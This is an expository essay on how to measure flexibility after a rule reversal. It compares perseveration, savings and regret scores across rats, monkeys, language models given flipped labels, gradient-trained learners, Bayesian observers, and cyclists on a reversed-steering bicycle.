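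Unfamiliar stimuli cause a different problem in animal experiments. Nilsson and colleagues discuss tests of whether attraction to the formerly correct stimulus or avoidance of the formerly wrong one slows a reversal. Each test pairs one of these stimuli with a new one. A rat that likes new things will seem quick to abandon its old choice and slow to accept the one it used to avoid. Nilsson and colleagues also describe an experiment that avoided this problem by using a third stimulus that was present from the start and rewarded half the time, both before and after the reversal. Occasional trials paired it with each of the other two stimuli, and the results showed that both attraction and avoidance guided the rats' choices.

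### Did the learner understand the new rule?

A learner that missed the announcement of a new rule can score as badly as one that understood the rule but could not apply it. To separate the two cases, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, added a "counterfactual comprehension check", an easier question whose answer also depends on which rule is in force. When they had language models add in base 9, where 10 comes after 8, they also asked for the number after a given one. When they swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess, they also asked where those pieces start. A model that passes the check has taken in the new rule, so if it fails the main task, the failure must have another cause.

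A check of whether a model can find a swapped rule has to use the new mapping. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) gave models a definition word for word from the codebook and asked which label it belonged to. Two of the models did well, yet their classification of real reports got worse when the label names were neutral or swapped. The codebook in the check had its original names, so a model could match a definition of a riot to RIOT without consulting the codebook. The results therefore don't show that the models could find the swapped rule but not follow it.

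Wu and colleagues call their checks heuristic because the checks rely on intuition about which questions are easier. Passing a check is also weak evidence that a learner can apply the rule quickly or many times in a row, as Shiffrin and Schneider's letter search showed.

### Five scores

**Immediate drop.** Let a₁ be accuracy over the last n trials before the switch and a₂ accuracy over the first n trials after it, each judged by the mapping then in force. Then

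immediate drop = a₁ − a₂.

The experimenter subtracts the no-switch group's drop over the same trials. The size of the drop can depend heavily on n. Rosa's three errors give a drop of 0.30 over ten cards but only 0.075 over forty, while Ivan's drop is 1 both times. A badly trained learner may also look flexible, because its accuracy before the switch limits how far it can fall.

**Perseveration length.** If k is the first trial after the switch on which the learner gives the response that B requires, then

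perseveration length = k − 1.

*Alterations in the functional neural circuitry supporting flexible choice behavior*, a study of autistic participants, counts perseverative errors in this way and calls regressive errors "failures to maintain set". Other researchers use other rules. In an invented run of twenty trials with two choices each, a learner makes four errors, then one correct response, six errors, two correct responses, one error and six correct responses.

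| What counts as perseveration | Score |
|---|---|
| Errors before the first correct response | 4 |
| The longest unbroken run of errors | 6 |
| All errors in runs of two or more | 10 |
| All errors until a block of sixteen trials has fewer than ten | 11 |

*Reversal Learning Performance in the XY∗ Mouse Model* uses the longest run, *Challenging the negative learning bias hypothesis of depression* uses runs of two or more, and *Stage-Dependent Effects of "Too Little and Too Much" Medial Prefrontal Activity*, a study of rats, uses the blocks of sixteen. The researchers in the rat study tried several rules and reached similar conclusions with each, so the choice of rule may not affect comparisons between groups within one experiment. But it does prevent readers from comparing raw scores across experiments.

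When there are many stimuli, a learner can make a long run of errors without being stubborn. Ivan's perseveration length is 40, but he never repeats a mistake on the same card. Counting errors separately for each card would show this.

**Regret after the switch.** Regret is the reward a learner misses by not choosing the best response. Let bₜ be the expected reward for the best response on trial t after the switch, and cₜ the expected reward for the response the learner chose. Over T trials,

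regret = (b₁ − c₁) + (b₂ − c₂) + … + (b_T − c_T).

If a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one 0, regret is the number of errors. Regret is more useful when rewards are uncertain. If the correct lever is rewarded 80% of the time and the other lever 20%, each wrong choice adds 0.6 to regret, even if that choice happens to be rewarded. Some regret is unavoidable after an unannounced switch, because even an ideal learner can't detect the change until it sees an unexpected outcome.

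**Savings.** For a switch experiment, Ebbinghaus' formula becomes

savings = 1 − (trials to master B after A) / (a fresh learner's trials to master B).

The result can be negative, as it was for Ivan. In *Assessing cognitive flexibility in mice using a custom-built touchscreen chamber*, mice made an average of 230 errors while learning the first mapping, 603.6 during the first reversal and 270.8 during the fifth. The study had no group of fresh learners, but using errors on the first mapping as a rough substitute gives savings of 1 − 603.6/230, or −1.62, for the first reversal and −0.18 for the fifth. Savings counted in trials would probably be less negative, because a mouse that still follows the old mapping is always wrong and so makes more errors in the same number of trials than an untrained mouse, which is sometimes right by luck.

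**Retention.** Let a_first be accuracy on A at the end of the first phase, a_later accuracy on A after training on B, and g the accuracy of a learner that guesses. Then

retention = (a_later − g) / (a_first − g).

A score of 1 means the learner has lost nothing, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. If accuracy on a two-choice task falls from 96% to 73%, the score is (73 − 50)/(96 − 50), or 0.5. After a two-choice reversal, a learner that mastered both mappings and still applies B scores −1, so the test needs a cue that A applies again. A group that learns A and then waits instead of training on B shows how much of the loss is ordinary forgetting.

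### Sorting the errors

After a reversal with two trays, every wrong answer is an old-rule error, even if the learner chose at random. Adding a third option helps distinguish perseveration from random choice. Nilsson and colleagues describe a task in which vervet monkeys chose among three stimuli, only one of them rewarded. The reversal moved the reward to one of the other two, and the remaining stimulus was never rewarded. A monkey that chooses at random picks the never-rewarded stimulus as often as the formerly rewarded one, so only the excess of old-rule errors over never-rewarded choices is evidence of perseveration.

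Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, sorted a language model's answers in a similar way. They rearranged the definitions in codebooks for political texts so that each label had a new meaning, and averaged the results over ten rearrangements.

| Answer matches | Protest reports | Reports of political violence |
|---|---|---|
| New mapping | 11% | 13% |
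| Original mapping | 56% | 21% |
| Neither, but a valid label | 32% | 65% |
| No valid label | 1% | 1% |

Scored only against the new mapping, the model had similar error rates on the two sets of reports (89% and 87%). But most errors on the protest reports are old-rule errors, while most errors on the violence reports match neither mapping. An explanation based on the labels' old meanings therefore fits the protest reports much better. The model was often wrong on the violence reports even with the original codebook (F1 of about 0.55), so it would probably have made many of those errors without a switch.

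Sorting also reveals changes that a score for following the exchanged definitions would miss. When Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on violence reports labelled by people, its agreement with the exchanged definitions fell by only 0.2 points, but its agreement with the original mapping rose by 29.4 points. Fine-tuning had replaced errors of other kinds with old-rule errors.

### A score that can only be zero

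In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested whether small language models can learn reversed labels from examples in a prompt. He gave eight models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, up to eight examples for each of eight classification tasks. In the flipped examples for the film-review tasks, he labelled positive reviews NEG and negative reviews POS. His main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero for every model on every task. He concluded that a few examples cannot make models of this size override the meanings of labels.

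The rate counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version. No answer can match both, because the flip changes every label. For a positive review, for example, the true label is POS and the flipped label is NEG.

| Imaginary model | Matches true label | Matches flipped label | Matches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the flipped examples | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 0% |
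| Follows the flipped examples perfectly | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Krishna Kumar's abstract describes the override rate as correctness under the flipped meanings, which would have been a reasonable measure, but the formula also requires the answer to be correct under the true meanings, which is impossible. Even a model that had learned the reversal perfectly would therefore have an override rate of zero, so the zero is no evidence about the models. Jerry Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) by comparing answers with the true labels alone. A model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would keep its usual accuracy.

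Krishna Kumar also reports that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model matched the flipped labels on 13.4% of short film reviews after one flipped example. After eight examples, it matched them on 52.6% of short reviews and 51.6% of longer ones. Across the eight models, the match rate on short reviews after eight examples ranged from 18.4% to 62.6%. The flipped examples clearly changed the answers, but no model came close to a complete reversal.

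On a task with four news topics, the Llama model's answers matched the true topic 43.9% of the time and the flipped topic 20.8%. The remaining 35.3% went to the other two topics, an average of about 17.7% each. The model thus chose the flipped topic only slightly more often than either of the other wrong topics on average, so the examples seem to have disrupted the old mapping more than they taught the new one. This supports a weaker version of Krishna Kumar's conclusion, that eight examples were not enough for these models to adopt a new mapping reliably.

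Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, measured agreement with flipped labels. All seven of their models, each with about a billion parameters, agreed more often when they saw flipped examples. But improvement alone does not show that a model has adopted the new mapping. In a two-choice task, a model that matches 10% of the flipped labels without examples would gain 40 percentage points if it switched to guessing at random.

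### What 50% can mean

A model that matches the flipped labels half the time in a two-choice task may be guessing on every item, or it may be following the new mapping on half the items and the old mapping on the rest. Repeated answers to each item can distinguish these cases, but a single answer cannot.

Suppose the experimenter asks a model about each of 100 reviews ten times, in separate runs. A guessing model will give a mixture of answers to nearly every review, and the chance that all ten answers to a given review agree is only 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. A model that has settled on the new mapping for fifty reviews and the old one for the other fifty will give the same answer to each review all ten times. Between these extremes, let p be the probability that the model answers a particular review by the new mapping. Two answers to that review agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p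 averages 0.5 over all the reviews, the average agreement is

agreement = 0.5 + 2 × (variance of p across reviews).

It is 0.5 for pure guessing, where p is the same for every review, and 1 for a stable mixture.

Two other patterns need separate checks. A model that always answers POS would also score 50% on a balanced set, and its answers would be consistent. Scoring positive and negative reviews separately would reveal this. A model might also apply the new mapping to every review in half of its runs and the old mapping in the rest. Repeating one review across runs would make this look like guessing, so the experimenter has to test many reviews in each run. Over forty reviews, a guessing model would match about twenty flipped labels in each run, while this model would match either none or all forty.

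Repetition is informative only if the answers can vary. Many experiments, including Krishna Kumar's, use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. If the probability is 51% for POS and 49% for NEG, the answer is POS every time, so a nearly even split looks like certainty. The experimenter can instead draw answers at random according to the model's probabilities, or read the probabilities directly. Krishna Kumar's figure of about 52% comes from greedy answers, so it cannot show how close the model was to guessing on any one review.

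## How fast each kind of learner should switch

Savings and perseveration length both measure how quickly a learner adapts. Slow adaptation is not a reliable sign of shallow learning, because speed also depends on the procedure that produces the learning. Two learners can have the same skill and lose it at very different rates after a reversal. Even a model with one adjustable number can show this.

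### Two learners with the same skill

Call the number w. The learner gives the first of two responses with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−w)

and otherwise gives the second. At w = 0 it is indifferent, and at w = 5 it gives the first response 99.3% of the time. Under mapping A the first response is correct. Both learners start at w = 0 and train until w reaches 5, and then the experimenter reverses the mapping.

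Training moves w in the direction that improves the learner's score, at a speed equal to the score's slope, which is how much the score changes per unit of w. The two learners differ only in what they use as a score.

The first does supervised learning with logarithmic loss, so its score is log p, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct response. The slope of log p is 1 − p, the learner's probability of error, so learning slows down as the learner improves. Crossing a short stretch of w takes the length of the stretch divided by the speed. The speed is 1/(1 + e^w), so each unit of w costs 1 + e^w units of time. Adding up these costs from 0 to w gives

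time to learn A = w + e^w − 1,

which is 152.4 for w = 5. More than 60% of that time goes on the last stretch, from 98.2% correct to 99.3%.

After the reversal, the score is log(1 − p) and its slope is −p. The learner is now wrong 99.3% of the time, so w falls at a speed of 0.993, close to the maximum. Each unit of w costs only 1 + e^−w, and the sum is

time to return to indifference = w + 1 − e^−w,

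or 6.0 for w = 5.

The second learner receives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and follows the exact policy gradient. This means that its score is the expected reward, and that w moves by the average over all the responses the learner might give, without the noise of individual trials. Under A the expected reward is p, with slope p(1 − p). Each unit of w costs 1/(p(1 − p)), which equals 2 + e^w + e^−w, and the sum is

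time to learn A = 2w + e^w − e^−w = 2w + 2 sinh(w),

or 158.4 for w = 5. After the reversal the expected reward is 1 − p, and its slope is −p(1 − p). Only the sign has changed, so the return to indifference also takes 158.4.

The first learner unlearns the mapping in 4% of the time it took to learn it, while the second takes as long to unlearn it as to learn it, even though both had w = 5 and would have answered every question alike. The second learner is slow because it gets rewards for the new response only when it tries that response, which at w = 5 happens about once in 149 choices.

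*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in general, the slope of the log-probability of success equals the slope of the expected reward divided by the probability of success. While the learners acquire A, they succeed at least half the time, so this division at most doubles the speed, and both kinds of learner take about the same time. Just after the reversal, the probability of success is 0.0067, so the division multiplies the speed by 149.

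The paper also proposes MaxRL, a method that moves a reward-trained learner towards the logarithmic score. The learner tries each problem several times per update and averages over only the successful tries. By the paper's formula, sixteen tries per update would make the second learner about 15 times as fast just after the reversal. It would still be far slower than the first learner, because in about 90% of updates none of the sixteen tries would succeed.

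### The criterion changes the verdict

So far the learners have only returned to indifference. An experimenter would usually wait until they had mastered mapping B, and compare them with a fresh learner that starts B at w = 0.

| Stage | Logarithmic loss | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Learn A to 99.3% | 152.4 | 158.4 |
| Return to indifference | 6.0 | 158.4 |
| Reach 90% on B after A | 16.2 | 171.7 |
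| Fresh learner reaches 90% on B | 10.2 | 13.3 |
| Ratio at 90% | 1.59 | 12.9 |
| Reach 99.3% on B after A | 158.4 | 316.8 |
| Fresh learner reaches 99.3% on B | 152.4 | 158.4 |
| Ratio at 99.3% | 1.04 | 2.0 |

With the full criterion, the supervised learner takes 1.04 times as long as a fresh one, and the policy-gradient learner takes 2.0 times as long. The 25-fold difference in relative unlearning time shrinks to a factor of about two because both learners spend so long on the final stretch of B that the time spent unlearning A matters less. With a 90% criterion, the ratios are 1.59 and 12.9. The policy-gradient learner's savings score for the same training run is −1.0 with the full criterion and −11.9 with the 90% criterion.

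More training before the switch also slows the reversal. If both learners train until w = 10, the supervised learner takes 11.0 units instead of 6.0 to return to indifference, and the policy-gradient learner takes about 22,000 instead of 158. Extra practice never speeds up a reversal in this model because it doesn't represent attention to a dimension that both mappings could share.

Fast unlearning does not show that a learner has a rule, either. Suppose a single number, w, determines the tray for all forty cards in Rosa and Ivan's pack. A learner with this one number has a rule, but if it follows the policy gradient, it takes as long to unlearn A as it took to acquire it. Another learner has a separate number for each card and trains with logarithmic loss. Acquisition and unlearning both take forty times as long because the cards share the training time, but unlearning still takes only 4%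 as long as acquisition. The item-by-item learner therefore looks more flexible if judged by relative speed, whereas testing both learners on held-out cards would still correctly show which one has a rule.

### How far the model carries over

The times are in arbitrary units, so only the ratios within each learner mean much. Real learners also have many adjustable numbers, sample their responses instead of averaging over them, and often use optimizers that rescale each update, a choice that Ashley and colleagues found affects relearning speed. These differences may change the size of the effect, but slow escape from a confident wrong choice is a known problem in reinforcement learning. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes how the usual estimator, which works from sampled responses, needs a huge amount of experience to leave a policy that strongly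 favours a poor option.

More options can make the problem worse. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) follows the exact policy gradient with three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The learner started with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so it nearly always chose the worst option. It first drifted towards an inferior option and needed over 7,000 updates to escape. Bad options cause this by lowering the average reward. A mediocre option that the learner favours is then better than average, so the updates strengthen it further.

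Mei and Osband's remedy gives less weight to responses that do worse than average, especially rare ones. In the three-option example, the learner escaped the trap much faster with this remedy. With two responses, the formula barely changes the first updates after a reversal, because there is no third option to create the trap. The learner is slow only because it seldom tries the correct response. To interpret differences in how long agents take to retrain on a pole-balancing task with reversed controls, one therefore needs to know the learning algorithm and how confident the agents were.

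### An observer that waits for evidence

An ideal observer that already knows both mappings doesn't need to relearn anything after a switch. It only has to work out which mapping is in force. If its feedback is right 80% of the time, a correct response brings a win on 80% of trials and a wrong response on 20%.

While the observer follows A, a loss has probability 0.8 if the mapping has switched and 0.2 if it hasn't. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by the ratio of these probabilities, so each loss multiplies the odds of a switch by 4. Each win divides them by 4. A win and a loss cancel out, and only the number of net losses, n, matters:

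odds of a switch = prior odds × 4^n.

The observer should change its response once the odds exceed 1, because B is then more likely than A to be correct. If the prior odds are 1 to 99, three net losses raise them only to 64 to 99, so the observer needs a fourth, which raises them to 256 to 99. If the prior odds are 1 to 9, two net losses are enough, since they raise the odds to 16 to 9.

After a real switch, the observer loses on 80% of trials and wins on 20%, so its losses outnumber its wins by an average of 0.6 per trial. It therefore needs about 6.7 trials (4/0.6) to accumulate four net losses, or about 3.3 (2/0.6) to accumulate two. Every response in that time is an old-rule error, so these are also its average perseveration lengths. Perseveration can therefore be rational, since this observer is making the best use of its information. A learner that abandoned A after every loss would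 often leave a mapping that was still correct.

The more evidence a learner requires before leaving A, the less often it leaves by mistake. If no switch has happened, the probability that bad luck will ever produce two net losses is 1/16, and for four it is 1/256. An observer that expects frequent switches accepts more false alarms in order to respond faster to real switches.

The reliability of the feedback matters as much. If feedback were always right, a single loss would prove that the rule had switched. If it is right 70% of the time, each loss multiplies the odds of a switch by only 7/3. An observer with prior odds of 1 to 99 needs six more losses than wins before a switch becomes more likely than not, which takes 15 trials on average. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the observer needs three more losses than wins, which takes 7.5 trials on average.

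This observer knows exactly how reliable the feedback is, considers only one possible switch, and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Its prior odds are also those at the moment of the switch. In a longer experiment, earlier wins would lower the odds, while the chance of a switch on each new trial would raise them. The largest simplification is that the observer already knows B, the second mapping. A rat facing its first reversal does not, but an animal with a long history of reversals may.

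The observer also learns as much from a loss on the old response as from a win on the new one, so unlike the policy-gradient learner, it can discover the switch without trying the new response. The same calculation gives a baseline for judging how much a language model perseverates after an unannounced rule change.

### Do monkeys infer the switch?

An animal that infers the switch should keep its old choice for a few trials and then change abruptly. One that gradually adjusts the value of each option should drift from one choice to the other, unless it learns very fast. Bartolo and Averbeck tested this with two macaques that chose between two options with uncertain rewards (*Prefrontal Cortex Predicts State Switches during Reversal Learning*, 2020). Bartolo and Averbeck took the monkeys' rapid switch in preference as evidence of inference.

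Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, analysed the same recordings further. The better option brought a reward 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. Each block of 80 trials contained one reversal, at a random point in the middle 20 trials. The monkeys typically reversed their choice a few trials after the true reversal, whereas an ideal observer starting from prior odds of 1 to 99 would need 15. This suggests that the monkeys had learned to expect a reversal around the middle of the block.

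It is hard to measure how abruptly the monkeys switch. They switch at different times in different blocks, so averaging the blocks around the true reversal would make even sudden switches look gradual. Kim and colleagues instead lined up the blocks on the trial at which the monkey's own choices appeared to reverse, but choosing the point of greatest change in each block makes any learner look more abrupt. A reviewer raised a similar objection to their neural analyses, asking whether the reversal trial only looked special because they had defined it by a change in behaviour. Kim and colleagues replied that earlier work had shown that neural activity predicts this trial, which justifies studying it but doesn't remove the bias.

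Marche, Trudel and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by comparing two tasks in *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*. Four macaques chose between left and right. In one task, when one option had a high chance of reward, the other usually had a low one. In the other task, the chances changed independently, so a failure on the left was no evidence about the right.

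| Consecutive unrewarded choices | Switched next, linked options | Switched next, independent options |
|---|---|---|
| One | 46.8% | 43.5% |
| Two | 73.0% | 52.9% |
| Three | 39.5% | 23.7% |

After two failures, the monkeys switched much more often when the options were linked than when they were independent, as expected if they treated failures as evidence of a reversal. A model that tracked the probability of a reversal also described most sessions with linked options better than one that tracked only each option's value. The simpler value model was better for most sessions with independent options.

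The last row of the table does not fit an ideal observer, which would be more likely to switch after three failures than after two. Marche and colleagues suggest that the monkeys sometimes lost interest in the task for a while. Selection probably contributes too, since a monkey reaches a third failure on the same option only if it did not switch after the second.

When feedback is reliable, practised monkeys can come close to the ideal switching speed. In *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories*, two monkeys learned which of eight stimuli predicted reward and which predicted punishment, and the experimenters occasionally reversed all eight at once. Nothing signalled the reversals, so even after long training both monkeys were wrong on the first trial after each one. They were then usually right on the other seven stimuli, much like Vaughan's pigeons.

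Other results count against describing monkeys as ideal observers. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted very small networks to the choices of Bartolo and Averbeck's two monkeys. A network with two units predicted choices on unseen trials better than an ideal Bayesian observer or any other standard model they tried. The monkeys' choices therefore had regularities that exact inference does not produce, though the monkeys may still have inferred reversals imperfectly.

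Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement-learning models that update values trial by trial to describe monkeys' choices on a very similar task, in *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*. In some sessions the monkeys also had to discover whether the picture or its location determined the reward, and they chose the better option less often than in sessions where only the picture mattered. The ideal observer above doesn't have to discover this, because it is given the two possible mappings from the start.

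Inference and gradual learning can also work together. In *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task*, Bouchacourt, Tafazoli and colleagues studied monkeys that switched among three rules. In their explanation, the monkeys quickly inferred which known rule applied, while a slower learning process kept revising the rules. On this account, how long an animal takes to adjust after a switch depends on whether it already knows the new rule.

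### Networks trained to switch like monkeys

Kim and colleagues also trained forty recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them and can carry information from one trial to the next. A network first made choices through a block of 24 trials and received signals indicating its choice and whether that choice was rewarded. An ideal observer then used the whole record to estimate when the reversal had happened. The researchers used this estimate to construct a target series of choices, which stayed with the initially better option until four trials after the estimated reversal and then switched to the other. Finally, they adjusted the network's weights by supervised learning to bring its choices closer to the target.

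The trained networks kept to one option despite occasional failures and switched abruptly after several in a row. Their switches were spread around the true reversal much as the monkeys' were. The researchers had trained them on abrupt switches with a delay like the monkeys', so the resemblance is not evidence that networks naturally come to infer reversals. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite other work in which networks that learned a related task without being trained on such switches still came to behave like an ideal observer.

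The teacher also had evidence that the networks lacked, because it estimated the reversal from the whole block, including trials after the point at which the network had to switch. A reviewer thought it would have been more natural to use only the evidence available at the time, or to train the networks directly on the task.

The networks show how a slow learning procedure can produce a fast switcher. Training changed their weights over many blocks, but afterward they could reverse their choices within a few trials without further weight changes, because their activity carried the evidence for a reversal. Kim and colleagues found a pattern of activity that strengthened after an unrewarded trial and weakened after a rewarded one, both in the networks and in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, where they had recorded between 573 and 1,023 neurons at a time. Artificially weakening the pattern in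 the networks tended to delay the switch, and strengthening it shortly before the switch tended to bring it forward. They did not manipulate the pattern in the monkeys, so in the animals its link to the choice remains a correlation.

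## Reversed bicycles, remapped keys and the survival of old habits

The monkeys that reversed their choices within a few trials were choosing between two responses they could already make. Knowing about a switch may help very little when it calls for a movement the learner has never practised. The best-known case is a bicycle belonging to Destin Sandlin, an engineer who makes educational videos. A friend altered it so that turning the handlebars left points the front wheel right, and vice versa. Sandlin expected to master it in minutes, but by his account it took him eight months of daily practice, while his six-year-old son needed two weeks (Halliday, *Discover The Backwards Brain Bicycle*).

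Halliday attributes the difference to children's more adaptable brains. One father and one son are weak evidence for that. The boy had only about three years of ordinary riding to overcome, and Sandlin had promised him a trip to Australia.

A cyclist stays upright by steering into a lean, which brings the wheels back under the rider's weight. On the reversed bicycle, the wheel must still turn into the lean, but the rider must turn the handlebars the opposite way. A machine that steered by formula would need one extra minus sign. People can state the new rule in a sentence and still fall off, so their slow adaptation doesn't show that they learned to ride as a set of separate responses.

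### Twenty novices and four enthusiasts

Magnard, Macaulay and colleagues (2024), in *Initial development of skill with a reversed bicycle*, studied twenty graduate students who knew how to ride a bicycle but had not ridden one for a year. The researchers explained the reversal and showed them how to steer. The students practised for ten minutes on each of eight weekdays. Before and after each session, they made five attempts to ride 20 metres in a straight line, and an attempt ended when a foot touched the ground.

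Nobody managed 20 metres on the first day. The average distance rose from 1.5 metres before any practice to 14.2 metres on the ninth day, but few riders improved steadily. Typically, a rider made little progress for some days and then improved quickly. An S-shaped curve with a slow start fitted the measured distances with a root-mean-square error of 1.30 metres, compared with 2.25 metres for the more usual learning curve, which rises quickly and then flattens. By the eighth day, ten fast learners had ridden the full distance in at least one pre-practice attempt. Five other students were still improving at the end, and five slow learners never reached the phase of rapid improvement.

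On the fifth and ninth days, right after five attempts on the reversed bicycle, the students got on a normal one and kept trying until they had ridden 20 metres. Four of the five slow learners needed more attempts on the ninth day than on the fifth (3, 8, 11 and 13 more). After eighty minutes of practice they could ride neither bicycle, which often frustrated them greatly. They could all ride the normal bicycle again after some failed attempts, without having to relearn it from scratch. The fast learners did better, but their handlebars wobbled more on the normal bicycle than before the experiment.

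Magnard and colleagues also tested four experienced riders, each with at least twelve hours of practice over eight weeks or more. All four rode both bicycles without a failed attempt and kept the handlebars equally steady on each. But after ten minutes of practice on the normal bicycle, all four still had more of a slow wobble, about one swing every two seconds, than any of the ten novices had before trying the reversed bicycle.

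This lasting deficit is less certain than the temporary one. Three of the four riders co-wrote the study, and nobody had measured their normal riding before they learned the reversed bicycle, so they may always have wobbled more. They may also have ridden more slowly, which requires larger turns of the wheel. The fast learners' before-and-after comparison is better evidence that practice on one bicycle harms riding on the other, but it cannot show how long the harm lasts.

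A later study, *Learning a reversed bicycle disrupts predictive control* by Nietschmann and Franklin, followed riders through four days of practice and measured the delay between the bicycle's lean and the rider's steering. The delay was consistently longer on the reversed bicycle. Nietschmann and Franklin conclude that cyclists normally anticipate the lean of a bicycle and cannot carry this prediction over to the reversed one. Some of the delay might also come from riders stopping to think which way to turn. Only some participants learned the inverted steering, and they did so gradually. Even a short time on the reversed bicycle reduced the distance people rode on a normal one and made their steering more erratic, which fits the slow learners' experience of losing the old skill before gaining the new one.

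### Unlearning, interference or a second skill

Magnard and colleagues' results don't suggest that practice erased anything, although they call the loss "unlearning". A rider whose skill had gone would need about as long to recover it as a beginner needs to acquire it, but these riders needed only a few more attempts. In ABA design terms, retention on the first attempt was poor and savings (the reduction in relearning time) were large.

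Interference explains this better. The rider still has the old skill but fails to produce it, or produces a mixture of two incompatible skills. Magnard and colleagues propose that the brain stores separate control modules and chooses between them based on the situation. At first, the reversed bicycle activates the normal module, and the rider falls. With practice, both modules become active together, and the rider can use neither bicycle. Eventually, each bicycle activates its own module. On this account, experienced riders have a second skill alongside the first, and the large wobble most of them showed just after changing bicycles gives them the feedback they need to select the right one. The two bicycles looked and weighed the same, so riders had no other cue until the first turn. If the account is right, bicycles of different weights or heights should cause less interference, but the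 researchers did not test this.

Their stronger claim, that riders unlearn the old skill before they start learning the new one, depends on a crude measure, the distance covered before a foot touches the ground. That distance could stay at two metres while a rider's corrections were already improving, so the slow learners may have been acquiring the new skill all along.

### Adapting a controller and building a new one

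Laboratory studies of reaching can distinguish these possibilities more precisely. The participant moves a cursor on a screen, and the experimenter changes how the cursor follows the hand. The cursor may move at a fixed angle to the hand's direction (a rotation) or as though reflected across a line (a mirror reversal).

Yang, Cowan and Haith (2021), in *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, describe three ways of coping with a changed mapping. A controller, in their sense, turns a goal and sensory information into muscle commands. Adaptation changes the settings of the existing controller. Re-aiming leaves the controller unchanged but gives it a false goal, such as a point to the right of the real target. *De novo* learning builds a new controller.

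Adaptation corrects errors automatically, which is why it fails under a mirror reversal. If the cursor lands to the left of the target, adaptation shifts the next movement to the right. This brings the cursor closer to the target if the experimenter has rotated it by a small angle. But if the experimenter has exchanged left and right, the cursor lands even further to the left, and repeating the correction increases the error. Adaptation fails with reversed steering for the same reason.

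The usual evidence of adaptation is an aftereffect, an error in the opposite direction once the experimenter restores normal feedback. Yang and colleagues trained ten people with a 90° rotation and ten with a mirror reversal. The participants reached for still targets and also followed a target that moved unpredictably at up to about two cycles per second, which left little time for re-aiming. Both groups learned to follow it. By the end, the rotation group compensated for 72.5° of the 90°. After the researchers removed the rotation and told the participants, the group's movements still deviated by 32.4°. The mirror group showed no reliable aftereffect. Yang and colleagues conclude that the mirror group had built a new controller and could go back to the old one.

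In *Distinct learning, retention, and generalization patterns in de novo learning* (2024), Gastrock, ’t Hart and Henriques found the same contrast within individuals. Thirty-two people learned both a 30° rotation and a mirror reversal, and only the rotation left clear aftereffects. The data from the first trials after training were about 30 times more probable if the two aftereffects differed than if they did not. It remained unclear whether the mirror reversal left a small aftereffect. In a second experiment, participants who returned after three or more days had retained the mirror skill. The skill also transferred substantially to the untrained hand and to targets in other parts of the screen.

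A new controller need not involve new movements. In *De novo sensorimotor learning through reuse of movement components*, participants performed a task controlled directly by the electrical activity of their muscles. The researchers found no evidence that the muscle activity in the last session differed from what participants could already produce in the first. They may have improved by choosing suitable commands from those they already had.

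If mirror learning leaves ordinary reaching intact, it is odd that learning to ride a reversed bicycle disrupts ordinary cycling. The difference may be partly due to how performance was scored. Yang and colleagues assessed tracking over forty seconds at a time, so briefly using the wrong controller would hardly affect the result. On a bicycle, the same brief error makes the rider put a foot down, which ends the attempt.

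The two tasks also differ in how much an explanation helps. Half of the participants in Gastrock and colleagues' first experiment received a description of the mirror reversal and a strategy for countering it, and they compensated at once. Magnard's riders received an explanation and a demonstration but still failed on the first day. Someone reaching for a still target can work out where to aim before moving, but a cyclist who is already tipping over has no time to work out which way to steer.

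### When knowing the rule makes people drift

People can get steadily worse at a task while following a correct rule, even when they have time to think. In Mazzoni and Krakauer's *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006), participants pointed at one of eight targets arranged in a circle, 45° apart. The researchers then rotated the cursor 45° anticlockwise. After participants had missed twice by about 45°, the researchers explained the rotation and told them to counter it by aiming at the next target clockwise.

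The strategy worked immediately, and errors fell to nearly zero. Over the following movements, however, errors grew again as the cursor drifted away from the real target and towards the neighbouring one, where the participants were aiming. Afterwards, they all described their frustration at this, and none could explain it.

The drift makes sense if the motor system corrects a different error from the one the person cares about. When someone aims at the neighbouring target, the motor system predicts that the cursor will go there. The cursor goes to the real target instead, so the person succeeds even though the prediction was off by 45°. Adaptation reduces that prediction error by turning the next movement further clockwise, and the cursor begins to miss the target.

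Two comparisons support this explanation. A second group, which had no strategy, adapted at a similar rate over the first 24 movements (34.9% of the rotation against 30.4%, not a significant difference). When participants in the first group aimed at the neighbouring target without any rotation, they could stop within one movement, so the strategy alone left no aftereffect. The aftereffects of the rotation took many movements to fade.

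Whether the motor system overrides an explicit strategy, as Mazzoni and Krakauer concluded, turned out to depend on how long people practise. When Taylor and Ivry (2011) extended the training in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, participants eventually changed their strategy to offset the growing errors. Deliberate and automatic learning can evidently happen at the same time, and an accuracy score measures only their combined effect.

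### Making people answer before they are ready

The forced-response method separates a fast process from a slow one by controlling how long a person has to prepare. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) used it in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* to look for an old mapping in people who had apparently replaced it.

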